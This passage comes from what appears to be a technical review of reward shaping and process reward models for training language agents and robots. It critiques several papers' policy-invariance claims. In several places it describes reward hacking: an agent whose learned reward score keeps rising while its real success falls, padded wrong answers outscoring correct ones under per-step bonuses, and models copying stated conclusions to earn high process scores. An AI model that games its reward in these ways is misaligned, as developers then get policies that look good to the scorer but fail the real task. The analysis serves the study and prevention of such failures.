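Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that act over many turns. After each batch, they rank attempts at the same task by outcome. They then train a second language model, their PRM, to raise the probability of the better attempts relative to the worse ones. This uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from comparisons. The reward for action a after history s is

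β log [π_PRM(a|s) / π_old(a|s)],

where π_old is the agent's policy before the current update and β is 0.05. If the PRM gives an action twice the probability that the agent did, the reward is about 0.035.

The experiments used WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The baseline was RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other attempts at the same task. The step rewards raised success from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on VisualSokoban, averaged over three runs.

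The third test was SOTOPIA, in which two language models with private goals converse and GPT-4o rates how well each goal was met. The paper reports gains of up to 14% when the agent talks to itself and 48% when it talks to GPT-4o. These are increases of 0.14 (from 7.92 to 8.06) and 0.48 (from 6.68 to 7.16) on a ten-point scale, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

The 2025 abstract states that the step rewards "act as potential-based shaping rewards". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped this claim and its supporting theorem in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*. They now argue that the PRM's training objective is equivalent to learning a reward for each step, such that the attempt with the higher total is more likely to be preferred. This explains what the totals mean, but it doesn't imply that adding the step rewards to training leaves the best policy unchanged.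 The reward formula, its use in training and the main results are the same in both versions.

The original theorem assumes that every attempt has a hidden utility, and that the chance of one attempt being preferred to another depends on the difference between their utilities. If the PRM fits these preferences perfectly, then up to a scale factor, an attempt's step rewards add up to its utility plus a constant for the task. The total therefore differs between attempts, and the terminal potential is the utility itself. Any step reward on a growing text is a potential difference, so calling these rewards potential-based guarantees nothing unless the terminal potential also meets some condition. If the utility ranked attempts exactly as the outcome reward does, summing the rewards would be harmless, as with exact prover advantages.

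A perfect fit is impossible on WebShop and VisualSokoban. A success is always preferred to a failure there, and no finite difference in utility makes a preference certain, so the probability ratios would have to become infinite. More basically, the training code never adds up the step rewards. Like process advantage verifiers, it scores each action separately, without later deductions, so the theorem about totals does not cover the updates that produced the results.

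In the 2025 version, if π_old is the current policy, the step rewards move the policy towards the PRM. An action's reward falls to zero when the agent gives it the same probability as the PRM does. The agent therefore partly imitates a second model trained on the same outcomes, including any unintended patterns that model has learned.

Liu and colleagues also claimed in 2025 that the step rewards are bounded, which would keep training stable. Their bound depends on the smallest probability the old policy gives to an action, which limits only how positive a reward can be. The reward can still be arbitrarily negative if the PRM gives an action almost no probability. They removed this argument from the 2026 main text too.

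### When a probability ratio is an optimal advantage

The log ratio of two policies does have an exact meaning in one case. Suppose training has reached the best possible policy π* for an outcome reward with a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference policy π_ref. Then

β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where both values include the future penalty. The right-hand side is an optimal advantage, so one could read step scores from two trained models without any step labels or extra completions.

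In the fraction problem, the reference model writes the correct step 3 with probability 0.625, and the best policy for β = 0.5 writes it with probability 0.873. The log ratio gives the correct step an advantage of 0.5 × log(0.873/0.625), or +0.17, and the slip an advantage of −0.54. These advantages differ from the reference model's +0.3 and −0.5 because the best policy also makes better choices later.

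For text, summing these advantages only repeats the outcome reward, as with a prover's advantages.

The identity holds only if training has reached the optimum with the same reference and the same β. Midway through training, a model's probabilities have also changed because of noise, imitation or an exploited reward, and the ratio includes these changes as if they were progress. In a random environment, the sum no longer cancels exactly, because chance events between actions also affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues' PRM does not meet these requirements because it trains alongside the agent, its reference changes at every update, and in SOTOPIA the next state depends on what the other speaker says.

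### Step scores in group-normalised training

GRPO and RLOO normally compare the total rewards of solutions to the same prompt. Exact shaping changes all these totals by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the comparison cancels it and it doesn't reduce noise. If a supposedly potential-based reward does have an effect when pooled with outcome rewards this way, it must have changed the totals by different amounts, which means the terminal condition has failed. TIPS could not be moved to GRPO in this form, and Xie and colleagues list its dependence on PPO as a limitation.

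Liu and colleagues tried two ways of combining their scores with the outcome reward. In one, they merged the step rewards with the outcome reward before computing advantages. In their main method, they normalised the outcome rewards across attempts and the step rewards across all steps in the group, then added the two. The table shows success rates from one run of each method.

| Credit | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
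|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards merged with the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Separately normalised advantages | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The 2025 theorem concerns an attempt's total reward, so it describes the merged version more closely than the version with separate normalisation, in which each step keeps its own credit. The merged version improved results less. Liu and colleagues say the comparison shows that final success needs to gate the credit for intermediate actions, but adding two advantages doesn't do this. If half the attempts succeed, a successful attempt has an outcome advantage of +1. An action in that attempt whose step reward is two standard deviations below average gets +1 − 2 = −1, so training makes it less likely. Similarly, training can make an action in a failed attempt more likely if its step reward is high enough.

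Separate normalisation also gives the step scores the same spread, whatever their original size. If the PRM scores the actions in a group almost equally, dividing by the small spread turns the noise in those scores into advantages as large as usual. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the outcome advantages are zero and the step scores alone determine the update.

Other step scores have been less reliable with this kind of normalisation. Xie and colleagues gave small rewards for working tool calls and, in one version, for search results that contained the answer. They normalised these rewards separately for each turn and added them to GRPO's outcome advantage. The average exact-match rate rose from 28.5% to 30.4% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 30.9% to 26.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, even though the tables show only the better of two versions for each model.

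### A score for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, wanted to reward well-organised reasoning as well as right answers. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare pairs of solutions for needless branches, repeated checks, gaps in the argument and local errors. All the solutions had correct final answers, so the comparisons concern the quality of the reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Thinking Reward Model (TRM) learned from 103,000 pairs to give a complete line of reasoning one score, q. The reward for a solution is

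r = y·(1 − α + α·sigmoid(q)),

where y is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the sigmoid function maps the score to a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1.

This reward does not preserve the full set of optimal policies for checked answers alone, although the paper states as a theorem that it does. The score enters only at the end, and it differs between solutions that reach the right answer to the same prompt. A rambling solution with the right answer is optimal if only the answer counts, but not if a tidier solution scores higher. A model able to write any solution will still answer correctly under its best policy, so every best policy for the new reward is also best for the old one.

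Even this can fail when a model's abilities are limited. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time, with sigmoid scores of 0.1, and another is right 80% of the time, with scores of 0.9. Their average rewards are 0.738 and 0.784, so training favours the less accurate policy. The damage is limited because a right answer always earns at least 0.8, while a wrong one, including an empty answer or a polite remark, earns nothing however highly the TRM scores it. The best policy under the new reward therefore has at least 80% of the highest accuracy the model could achieve.

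Zhang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO. They compared the TRM against a reward based only on checked answers and against an existing PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, used in the same formula. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science and general reasoning, then on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Checked answers only | With ReasonFlux-PRM | With the TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 / 32.5 | 17.5 / 33.3 | 19.4 / 35.7 |
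| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 / 44.0 | 30.1 / 44.5 | 31.1 / 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 / 20.4 | 29.8 / 23.2 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

The TRM had the highest average in every case, 1 to 2.4 points above the PRM. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, test accuracy rose along with the TRM's score, so this run showed no sign of exploitation. The tables do not show how much results vary between training runs.

Group normalisation probably explains much of the TRM's influence. If a group has two wrong solutions and two right ones that earn 0.88 and 0.92, the normalised advantages are −1 for the wrong solutions and +0.96 and +1.04 for the right ones, so the TRM has little effect. If all four solutions are right, and two earn 0.88 and two earn 0.92, the advantages are −1 and +1. Training then pushes down a correct solution with slightly less tidy reasoning as strongly as a wrong answer in the first group.

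In such a group, α makes no difference, since dividing by the spread removes it. Checked answers alone would give these solutions zero advantage, so the only update comes from the TRM. This may well help the model learn, but the small α does not keep the TRM's influence small.

A second theorem in the paper has the same form as the improvement bound of Setlur and colleagues, with the alignment term added. If improvement means higher accuracy, this theorem fails in a similar way, because it implies that even a model that is always right will improve as long as its solutions get different TRM scores.

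### Shaping the training target for an agent

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. His method, AgentPRM, alternates between training a PRM and training the agent. The PRM learns the expected outcome of each action, Q^π(s, a), from the agent's own attempts. The agent then learns to choose actions with high PRM scores, and is penalized for moving away from the policy that made those attempts. Three rounds raised the success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%.

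A separate experiment brings in a reference policy μ with a success rate of 65%. The PRM's training target becomes

(1 − α)Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a), with A^μ(s, a) = r + γV^μ(s′) − V^μ(s).

The advantage A^μ is the reward after shaping with V^μ as the potential and the task's discount factor as γ. But the agent compares actions by this one-step quantity, without adding later terms. V^μ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so the ranking of actions depends on (1 − α)Q^π + αQ^μ. The experiment used α = 0.5, which weights both policies' Q-values equally and gives the same ranking as the effective reward of Setlur and colleagues with a weight of 1.

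This target can give the higher score to an action that suits the reference policy better than it suits the agent. Choudhury treats it as a way to stabilise training, and notes that α = 1 amounts to imitation learning. True potential-based shaping could not have stabilised this agent, because training compares pairs of actions from the same state, so any potential of that state cancels out.

With 10,000 attempts and no shaping, the agent's success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. With shaping, it rose steadily to 82% over 700 updates. The shaped agent had more information, since V^μ came from 70,000 attempts by the reference policy. Choudhury says training was stable because this better-trained estimate offsets noise in the PRM's targets. The result supports using a good reference policy when data are scarce, but it doesn't test policy invariance.

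The paper also shows how an agent exploits a learned Q-value. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, success peaked at 82% and fell to 70% after 400 updates, while the score the PRM gave kept rising. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their disagreement would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose. Retraining the PRM on the updated agent's attempts allowed further progress in later rounds.

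He also compared PRMs that predict Q-values with PRMs that only learn which of two actions in a state is better. The agents performed about equally well with either. Setlur and colleagues had found that the choice mattered, but their algorithm, unlike his, did not compare actions from the same state.

### Comparisons with a plain bonus

Isolating the effect of the potential form would require training two models with the same learned score, outcome reward and algorithm. At every step, one model would receive the change in the score as a reward, with a terminal potential of zero, and the other would receive the score itself. None of these four systems has been tested this way, so the table lists the closest comparisons.

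| Study | Comparison | Result | Why it does not isolate the potential form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Changes in the teacher's confidence against new maxima only | 40.9% against 35.2% exact matches | The second version is not a plain bonus, and the first may lack a zero terminal potential |
| Xie and colleagues | Changes in the teacher's confidence against rule-based turn rewards, both with PPO | 40.9% against 29.5% exact matches | The scores come from different sources |
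| Liu and colleagues | Separately normalised step rewards against merged ones | 89.1% against 81.3% success on WebShop | Neither version uses a state potential |
| Zhang and colleagues | TRM against a PRM in the same formula | 46.0% against 44.5% in mathematics on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Both scores enter only at the end |
| Choudhury | Shaped against unshaped training target | Steady rise against a fall to 32% | No version adds the reference policy's value as a bonus, and the shaped agent has more data |

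Two earlier studies came closer to comparing a learned score used directly as a reward with the same score used as a shaping potential. Gao and colleagues used one PRM both as a raw bonus and in a method called Delta, which is not potential-based shaping. Setlur and colleagues compared rewarding a prover's success rate with rewarding the change in that rate. This tests the effect of subtracting the previous score, but not the effect of the differences cancelling over a whole solution.

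## What happened when robots were trained with learned progress potentials?

Robots have usually learned faster with learned progress potentials than with outcome rewards alone, but the benefit depended heavily on the progress model. On one set of ten simulated tasks, the same shaping formula raised success by 10 points with one progress model and lowered it by 10 points with another. The formula doesn't change which policy is best with either model, as long as something other than the progress model decides whether the task has succeeded. But only a better progress model helps early in training, when the robot has rarely succeeded and has little else to guide it.

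### What a camera image leaves out

The theorem requires a potential that is a function of the state, but a progress model scores images, and an image often omits part of the state. Tan and colleagues note that a single image may not distinguish a gripper closing on an object from one letting go, and can't show how many times a robot has already scrubbed a test tube. If the task requires ten strokes, the images after the third and the eighth may look identical and get the same score.

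The theorem still holds because each state has only one score, even if many states share it. The shaping rewards cancel as usual, and every policy's return shifts by the same amount, including policies that see only the images. But shaping gives no credit for strokes four to eight, so the robot has to learn their value from the outcome reward.

Extra cameras reduce the problem. When Tan and colleagues' model sorted 180 recordings of three tasks into successes, partial successes and failures, it was right 83.9% of the time with one camera and 92.8% with several. Including earlier images also helps, provided the code handles the resulting dependence on history consistently.

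Missing information can change the best policy if the progress model is also used to detect when the task is complete. For example, if a plug resting against a socket looks the same in the camera images as a fully inserted one, the robot can earn the outcome reward without inserting the plug.

### Robo-Dopamine

Robo-Dopamine, built by Tan and colleagues, uses a progress model trained on about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and human hands. People marked the key moments in each recording, and the labels give each stretch between them an equal share of the progress, so a brief insertion can count as much as a long reach.

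The model compares images from before and after a change and predicts how much of the remaining task the change completed. An increase in progress from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as +50%, because it covers half the remaining distance. A drop from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −50%, because it loses half the progress made so far. The final score averages three estimates, which compare the current images with the previous state, the start and the goal. The training data include pairs of frames in reverse order to teach the model about lost progress. These pairs show a successful task being undone, which may look quite different from a real failure, such as a cup slipping out of a gripper.

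The table shows success rates and, in brackets, the number of practice episodes each method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

| Training | Simulation, 10 tasks | Real robots, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | 9.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 79.9% (560) | 68.0% (183) |
| Outcome reward plus progress shaping | 81.0% (395) | 95.2% (150) |

In simulation, training with and without shaping reached about the same success rate, but shaping needed 29% fewer episodes. This is what one would expect from a useful potential that leaves the best policy unchanged. On real robots, shaping also led to a much higher final success rate, probably because the robots without it had not finished learning. The episode counts understate this advantage because they measure how long each method took to reach 80% of its own final rate, which is a 76% success rate with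 shaping but only 54% without it.

According to the abstract, the progress model adapts to a new task from a single demonstration. But the algorithm that trains the policy on real robots starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a person intervenes during training to correct unsafe actions.

Tan and colleagues also removed parts of the system and retrained on three real-robot tasks.

| Version | Success rate |
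|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| Comparison with the previous state only | 70.0% |
| Comparison with the start only | 65.7% |
| Comparison with the goal only | 62.5% |
| No adaptation to the new task | 63.2% |
| No policy-invariant shaping | 41.3% |

Removing the correct shaping formula caused the largest drop. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the "semantic trap", their term for the stalling that plain differences in progress encourage.

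This ablation is the best evidence that the discount factor in the shaping formula matters in practice, but it may have changed more than the discount. The paper introduces the plain-difference reward without an outcome reward. If the ablated version also lacked an outcome reward, the robot in the earlier peg example would need to be more than 90% sure of success before trying, instead of the 45% required with one.

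The correct formula also penalizes waiting from the start of training, while plain differences do not. The 44-point drop may therefore reflect slower exploration as well as a different best policy.

The other ablations keep the correct formula, so changing the potential alone should affect only the speed of learning. But this system also gives the outcome reward when the progress score reaches 0.95, so a worse estimator can reward the robot for false successes. The ablations do not separate this effect from that of poorer guidance. The 92.8% accuracy at sorting recordings does not show whether false successes affected the results, because that test used a different rule for success and its recordings did not come from a robot learning to raise the score.

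The last step of an episode may also cause a problem, because the proof covers episodes that never end and the reward formula has no separate rule for a final state. If the code keeps the final score and adds no estimate of later rewards, a robot that waits at a score of 0.9 until time runs out keeps that 0.9. Finishing would earn about 1.95, so just before the time limit the robot should attempt the insertion only if its chance of success is above 46%.

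### False progress in unfamiliar states

A robot that is still learning reaches states that no demonstration contains, and a progress model may score them far too high. Tan and colleagues propose an optional check for this. They observed that the estimate based on the start and the estimate based on the goal tend to disagree in unfamiliar states. The check gives each new estimate a weight of

w = exp(−α·d²),

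where d is the gap between the two estimates divided by their average, and α sets how strict the check is. With α = 20, the value listed for their simulation experiments, estimates of 0.65 and 0.55 get a weight of 0.57. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 get a weight of about 0.0001, so the score stays almost exactly where it was.

The check helps early exploration, since the robot no longer gets a large shaping reward for reaching an unfamiliar state. In Robo-Dopamine it also protects the best policy, because an unfamiliar state that fails the check cannot raise the score past 0.95 and trigger the outcome reward. But if both estimates make the same mistake, the false score gets full weight. And if the robot drops an object somewhere unfamiliar, the score stays at its previous high value, so the drop isn't penalized at first.

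### Training the model on stalls and drops

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses lost progress by training on robots' real mistakes. Time-based labels are wrong for these recordings, and percentages are hard to assign. After a cup falls back onto the table, it is hard to say how much of the task is complete, but the robot has clearly lost progress. Annotators therefore marked when progress stalled, fell or recovered, without assigning percentages.

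Training turns these marks into constraints on the scores. While a robot is stalled, its score should stay within 0.02 of its value when the stall began. If a cup slips and the robot picks it up again, the scores in between should be at least 0.1 below those before the slip and after the recovery (the margin shrinks when these scores are near zero). If the robot never recovers the cup, the score should stay at least 0.1 below its level before the slip. Time labels from clean successes set the overall scale.

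The shaping code follows the theorem's conditions closely. The progress model stays frozen while the policy learns. The robot acts in blocks of up to five steps, and the code discounts the next score once for each step in the block. In simulation, the potential is zero both at success and at the time limit, and the algorithm adds no estimate of later rewards in either case. The outcome reward comes from the simulator's success check or, on real robots, from a human operator's judgment, so errors in the progress model don't affect it.

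Nie and colleagues tested the method on four suites of ten tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. In every condition, the robot learned corrections to the same pretrained policy. They compared their model with the one from Robo-Dopamine and with Robometer, a model trained on time labels, success labels and comparisons between whole recordings. All three models supplied potentials for the same shaping formula. The table gives average success rates over five runs per task.

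| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| Plus shaping with Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| Plus shaping with Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Plus shaping with Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

Event2Reward improved success by an average of 18 points over outcome rewards alone. On the Goal suite, Robometer did 10 points worse than no shaping. Policy invariance did not prevent this, because it guarantees only that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Robometer's potential probably slowed learning so much that the robot could not catch up within its training budget of 200,000 steps.

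The comparison understates what Robo-Dopamine can do. Its model adapted to each task from one demonstration, while the other two had 200 recordings per suite. Nie and colleagues also used only the estimate that compares the current images with those from the start. In Tan and colleagues' ablation, using that estimate alone cut success from 85.0% to 65.7%.

Most of Event2Reward's advantage may come from its 200 task-specific recordings, which include marked mistakes, rather than from its much larger annotated dataset. When Nie and colleagues skipped the training stage that uses the large dataset, success on the Object suite fell from 72.2% to 70.1%.

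They also trained real robot arms for 30 minutes per run, with three runs for each task and reward.

| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three object-handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Plus shaping with Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Plus shaping with Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

In a separate test with one run per method, a robot reached ten consecutive successful plug insertions after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and after about 45 minutes with outcome rewards alone.

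### Potentials from general-purpose models

Müller and Kudenko learn their potential from a small vision language model's comparisons of images. Their method needs only a description of the goal, with no demonstrations or annotators. It adapts RL-VLM-F, an earlier system that used a score learned from such comparisons as the reward itself. They tested their method in Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, and report that using the score as a potential made learning faster and resisted reward hacking.

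The robot first explores without shaping, and the model then compares images from that exploration. The potential is therefore trained on a new state only after the robot has visited it, so its guidance is weakest where exploration is hardest. Retraining improves the potential as the robot reaches new states. A training loss designed to tolerate wrong labels brought no improvement.

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language agents rather than robots. They use ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks that Choudhury also used, and ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. For each task, they build a list of milestones from the task description and one successful attempt. A frozen vision language model then judges which milestone the agent has reached, and each milestone has a fixed potential between 0 and 1.

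The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The baseline is GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

| Model | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

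Success rose in all six cases, by about 5 points on average. But Zhao and colleagues deliberately give up policy invariance. They compute each shaping reward with the discount factor γ, then sum the rewards using a smaller discount factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The intermediate potentials no longer cancel, so the agent gets more reward for making progress early.

This can change which action is best. Take γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, and suppose the agent's potential is 0.4. One action reaches the next milestone, where the potential is 0.6, and then leads nowhere, for a return of 0.2. Another leads to certain success 20 steps later, with all the progress on the last step. The final reward is 1.6 (0.6 for progress plus 1 for success), but discounting reduces it to 0.19, so the agent prefers the dead end. With ρ = 1, the returns would be 0.2 and 1.6.

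It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the potentials, because the method differs from the baseline both in adding potentials and in giving each action its own discounted return. A run with a separate discounted return for each action but no potentials would show how much each change contributes.

### Does offline accuracy predict a better policy?

Researchers usually test progress models on recordings before using them in training, but these tests have poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performs. Tan and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) between their model's scores and the true order of frames in recordings. When Nie and colleagues used that model for shaping, with the handicaps described above, it did slightly worse on the Goal suite than no shaping. A model can do well on the frame-order test if its score always rises during a successful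 demonstration, even if it would also rise while a robot drops something.

Nie and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training several versions of one progress model from the same starting point and using each to train robots on four LIBERO-10 tasks. The table shows how often the score was lower after a lasting loss of progress than before it, and how much the score varied within a recording. The last two columns give the robot's average success over training and its final success.

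| Training data for the progress model | Losses scored correctly | Range of scores | Average success | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress model (outcome reward only) | – | – | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Time labels | 41.6% | 0.593 | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time labels and comparisons of whole recordings | 48.6% | 0.568 | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Marked events only | 58.9% | 0.002 | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Time labels and marked events | 54.5% | 0.510 | 36.7% | 74.7% |

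The version trained on comparisons of whole recordings picked the successful recording from a pair 95% of the time, but it was no better for shaping than training on time labels alone. The shaping reward depends on when progress rises or falls, and a model can pick the better recording without detecting this. Even the best version failed to lower its score in almost half of the comparisons after a lasting loss, so a potential can speed up learning considerably while being very inaccurate.

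The version trained only on marked events was the most accurate about losses but produced the worst policies. Its scores all lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so the shaping rewards were close to zero. Multiplying the potential by a few hundred would have made the differences large enough to guide the robot without changing which policy was best, but Nie and colleagues kept the multiplier at 1 for every version.

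Because these scores were tiny, the reward was almost identical to the outcome reward alone. Average success still differed by 7 points and final success by 9, presumably because of chance differences between runs. The 5-point gain in average success from time labels is smaller than that, so it could also be chance. The 22-point gain from combining time labels with marked events is much larger, so it is unlikely to be noise.

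Zhao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, but only weakly, because the comparison is between two different games. Their evaluator identified the right milestone 86.7% of the time in ALFWorld and 70.0% in ScienceWorld, but success improved by an average of 5.1 points in both.

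## Are learned state potentials safer than learned per-step bonuses?

A learned state potential is safer than a learned per-step bonus against the risk that scoring errors will change which policy is best. The largest undeserved reward from a bonus grows with the length of the solution. For a potential, this reward has a fixed limit if the potential keeps its final score, and is zero if the potential drops to zero at the end. A potential does not prevent other training failures. It also cannot teach the policy anything that the outcome reward leaves out, such as a preference for right answers reached by sound reasoning.

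### The same scores under three rewards

Suppose a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1. A correct solution has four steps that score 0.8 each, and a heavily padded wrong solution has twenty steps that score 0.9 each. The table also includes a correct solution padded to twenty steps that score 0.8 each. The PRM's part of the reward has a weight of 0.1, the outcome reward is 1, there is no discounting, and the bare problem scores 0.5.

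| Use of the scores | Right, 4 steps | Right, 20 steps | Wrong, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every step | 1.32 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Potential that keeps its final score | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| Potential that ends at zero | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

With the bonus, the wrong answer earns 0.1 × 20 × 0.9 = 1.8, while the short right answer earns 1 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.8 = 1.32. Fifteen steps would be enough for the wrong answer to earn more than the short right one. As in the fraction problem, a padded right answer earns even more, but beyond 100 steps a wrong answer of the same length earns more than the padded right one.

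A per-step bonus with weight w can add as much as wL of undeserved reward over L steps. Discounting limits this to w/(1 − γ), which is still 10 for w = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

If the potential keeps its final score, the intermediate scores cancel and only the last one matters. The wrong answer gains 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.01 on the right one, regardless of its length. This gain cannot exceed the weight w, so a weight below 1 cannot give a wrong answer more total reward than a right one. But if training penalizes drift from the starting model with strength 0.05, an extra 0.01 still multiplies the wrong answer's odds by 1.22. If the potential ends at zero instead, the right answer's total reward stays exactly 1 higher.

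It isn't always clear which kind of potential a method uses. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, cites the 1999 theorem with a terminal potential of zero. Its own process signal is Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), the change in potential between two points in an attempt, where the potential at each point is the outcome reward of a trial answer. Unless something later subtracts Φ(s₂), attempts with a better second trial answer earn more in total, up to a fixed limit. The paper presents the theorem as a soundness argument rather than a guarantee for the whole system, because the trial answer only approximates the state's value and the training algorithm normalises rewards across groups of attempts.

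### What can still go wrong

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that any system that learns from a language model's feedback should use the potential form or justify not using it, because the worst a poor potential can do is slow learning. But when the training budget is limited, slower learning means a worse final policy, as the robot tests with Robometer showed.

Bahrpeyma recommends reporting three kinds of safety separately. Objective safety means the added reward preserves the intended best policy, and it is the only kind a correct potential provides. Optimisation stability means learning stays stable while the reward changes. Distributional robustness means the scores remain accurate in the states the changing policy reaches.

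*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines reward hacking as ending up with behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one, which fits this first kind. By this definition, an agent that wastes most of its training budget on a misleading potential isn't hacking the reward, but its designers still get a bad policy.

Shaping does not alter the average policy-gradient update, so the local optima, which are policies that no small change improves, stay the same. A bad potential can still affect which local optimum a run reaches, because each update uses only a few samples.

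Suppose the potential is the negative of the estimated number of remaining steps, and it is −5 in the current state. The agent chooses between two steps with equal probability. One leads to an outcome reward of 1 and the other to 0.5. Shaping adds 5 to the return-to-go of both. The table shows the probability of the better step after one policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 1.

| Step tried first | Without shaping | With a potential of −5 |
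|---|---|---|
| Better step | 62% | 95% |
| Worse step | 44% | 6% |

The average change in the log-odds is the same in both columns, but with shaping the agent largely commits to whichever step it tries first. If that is the worse step, it then chooses the better one only about once in 17 attempts. Large batches make this less likely, and an accurate critic removes the added 5 before the update.

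*Beyond Imitation* (2025) tested such a term in language-model training. The method learns a reward for each token from a model trained on demonstrations. The full reward includes V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁), which is potential-based shaping with −V as the potential and no discounting. In theory, removing this term does not change the best policy, but the models trained with it did worse on every test, typically by 2 to 7 percentage points in win rate. The paper attributes the drop to noise in V and to shifts in the return that depend on a token's position and are hard for the training algorithm to fit.

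Results for other algorithms also suggest that the effect of shaping depends on details the theorem does not cover. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) studies agents that usually take the action that looks best and sometimes take a random one. Shaping does not change the paper's measure of how hard a task is to explore. The paper attributes the speed differences seen in practice to starting values that are too high or too low.

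A potential also preserves every fault in the outcome reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) documents models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. The paper conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because a guess that passes the check earns the same full reward as a derived answer, while giving up earns nothing. A potential that ends at zero adds the same amount to both rewards, so it leaves this incentive in place even if the PRM can distinguish the two answers.

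For many tasks, such as writing an essay, no checker can supply an outcome reward. Policy invariance is then an empty guarantee, because there is no task reward whose optimal policy shaping could preserve. Bahrpeyma makes this point about systems in which a learned reward replaces the task reward. As with the training runs that relied on PRM scores alone, a potential that ends at zero would remove the incentive to learn as well as the incentive to exploit.

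### Rewards that are meant to change the best policy

The main argument for bonuses is that the outcome reward may not capture everything the designers want. If they want derivations rather than lucky guesses, a derivation must receive more total reward than a guess with the same answer, which necessarily changes the best policy. It is then useful to ask whether the score measures what they want and how far an error in it can shift the model's behaviour.

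*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a check of the reasoning process to the reward raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 4 to 5% on problems harder than those in training. The mixture with the best balance weighted the final answer at 0.2 and the process check at 0.8. A stricter version, which rewarded a right answer only if the process also passed, brought substantial improvements too.

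With the 0.2/0.8 mixture, a wrong answer whose process passes the check earns 0.8, and a right answer whose process fails earns 0.2. This does little harm if the check is accurate, because reasoning that is correct throughout rarely ends in a wrong answer. A learned score could make this a serious problem. *H²R* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics, scores the structure and fluency of the reasoning. Without a safeguard, 34.2% of incorrect responses received high process scores. The paper explains that the problem often states the claim to be proved, so a model can copy the conclusion and put invalid steps before it.

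*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wide search across three model sizes and two datasets found no process reward that gave the model a useful learning signal. The designs divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, line or explicit tags. The scores came from a language model judge, from matching intermediate values against rules, or from the model's own uncertainty. Some designs rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and others combined the two rewards. When a plausible reward existed, it differed so much between linear algebra and logical inference that it could not serve as a general method.

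The gains from process advantages, which can credit a good step in a failed attempt, also support giving up policy invariance in some cases.

### One-time milestone bonuses

A milestone bonus rewards the agent the first time it reaches a subgoal in an episode. Without discounting, this is the same as shaping with a potential that counts the milestones reached and keeps its final value when the episode ends. Repeating a subgoal earns nothing, so the total cannot exceed M, the sum of all milestone bonuses.

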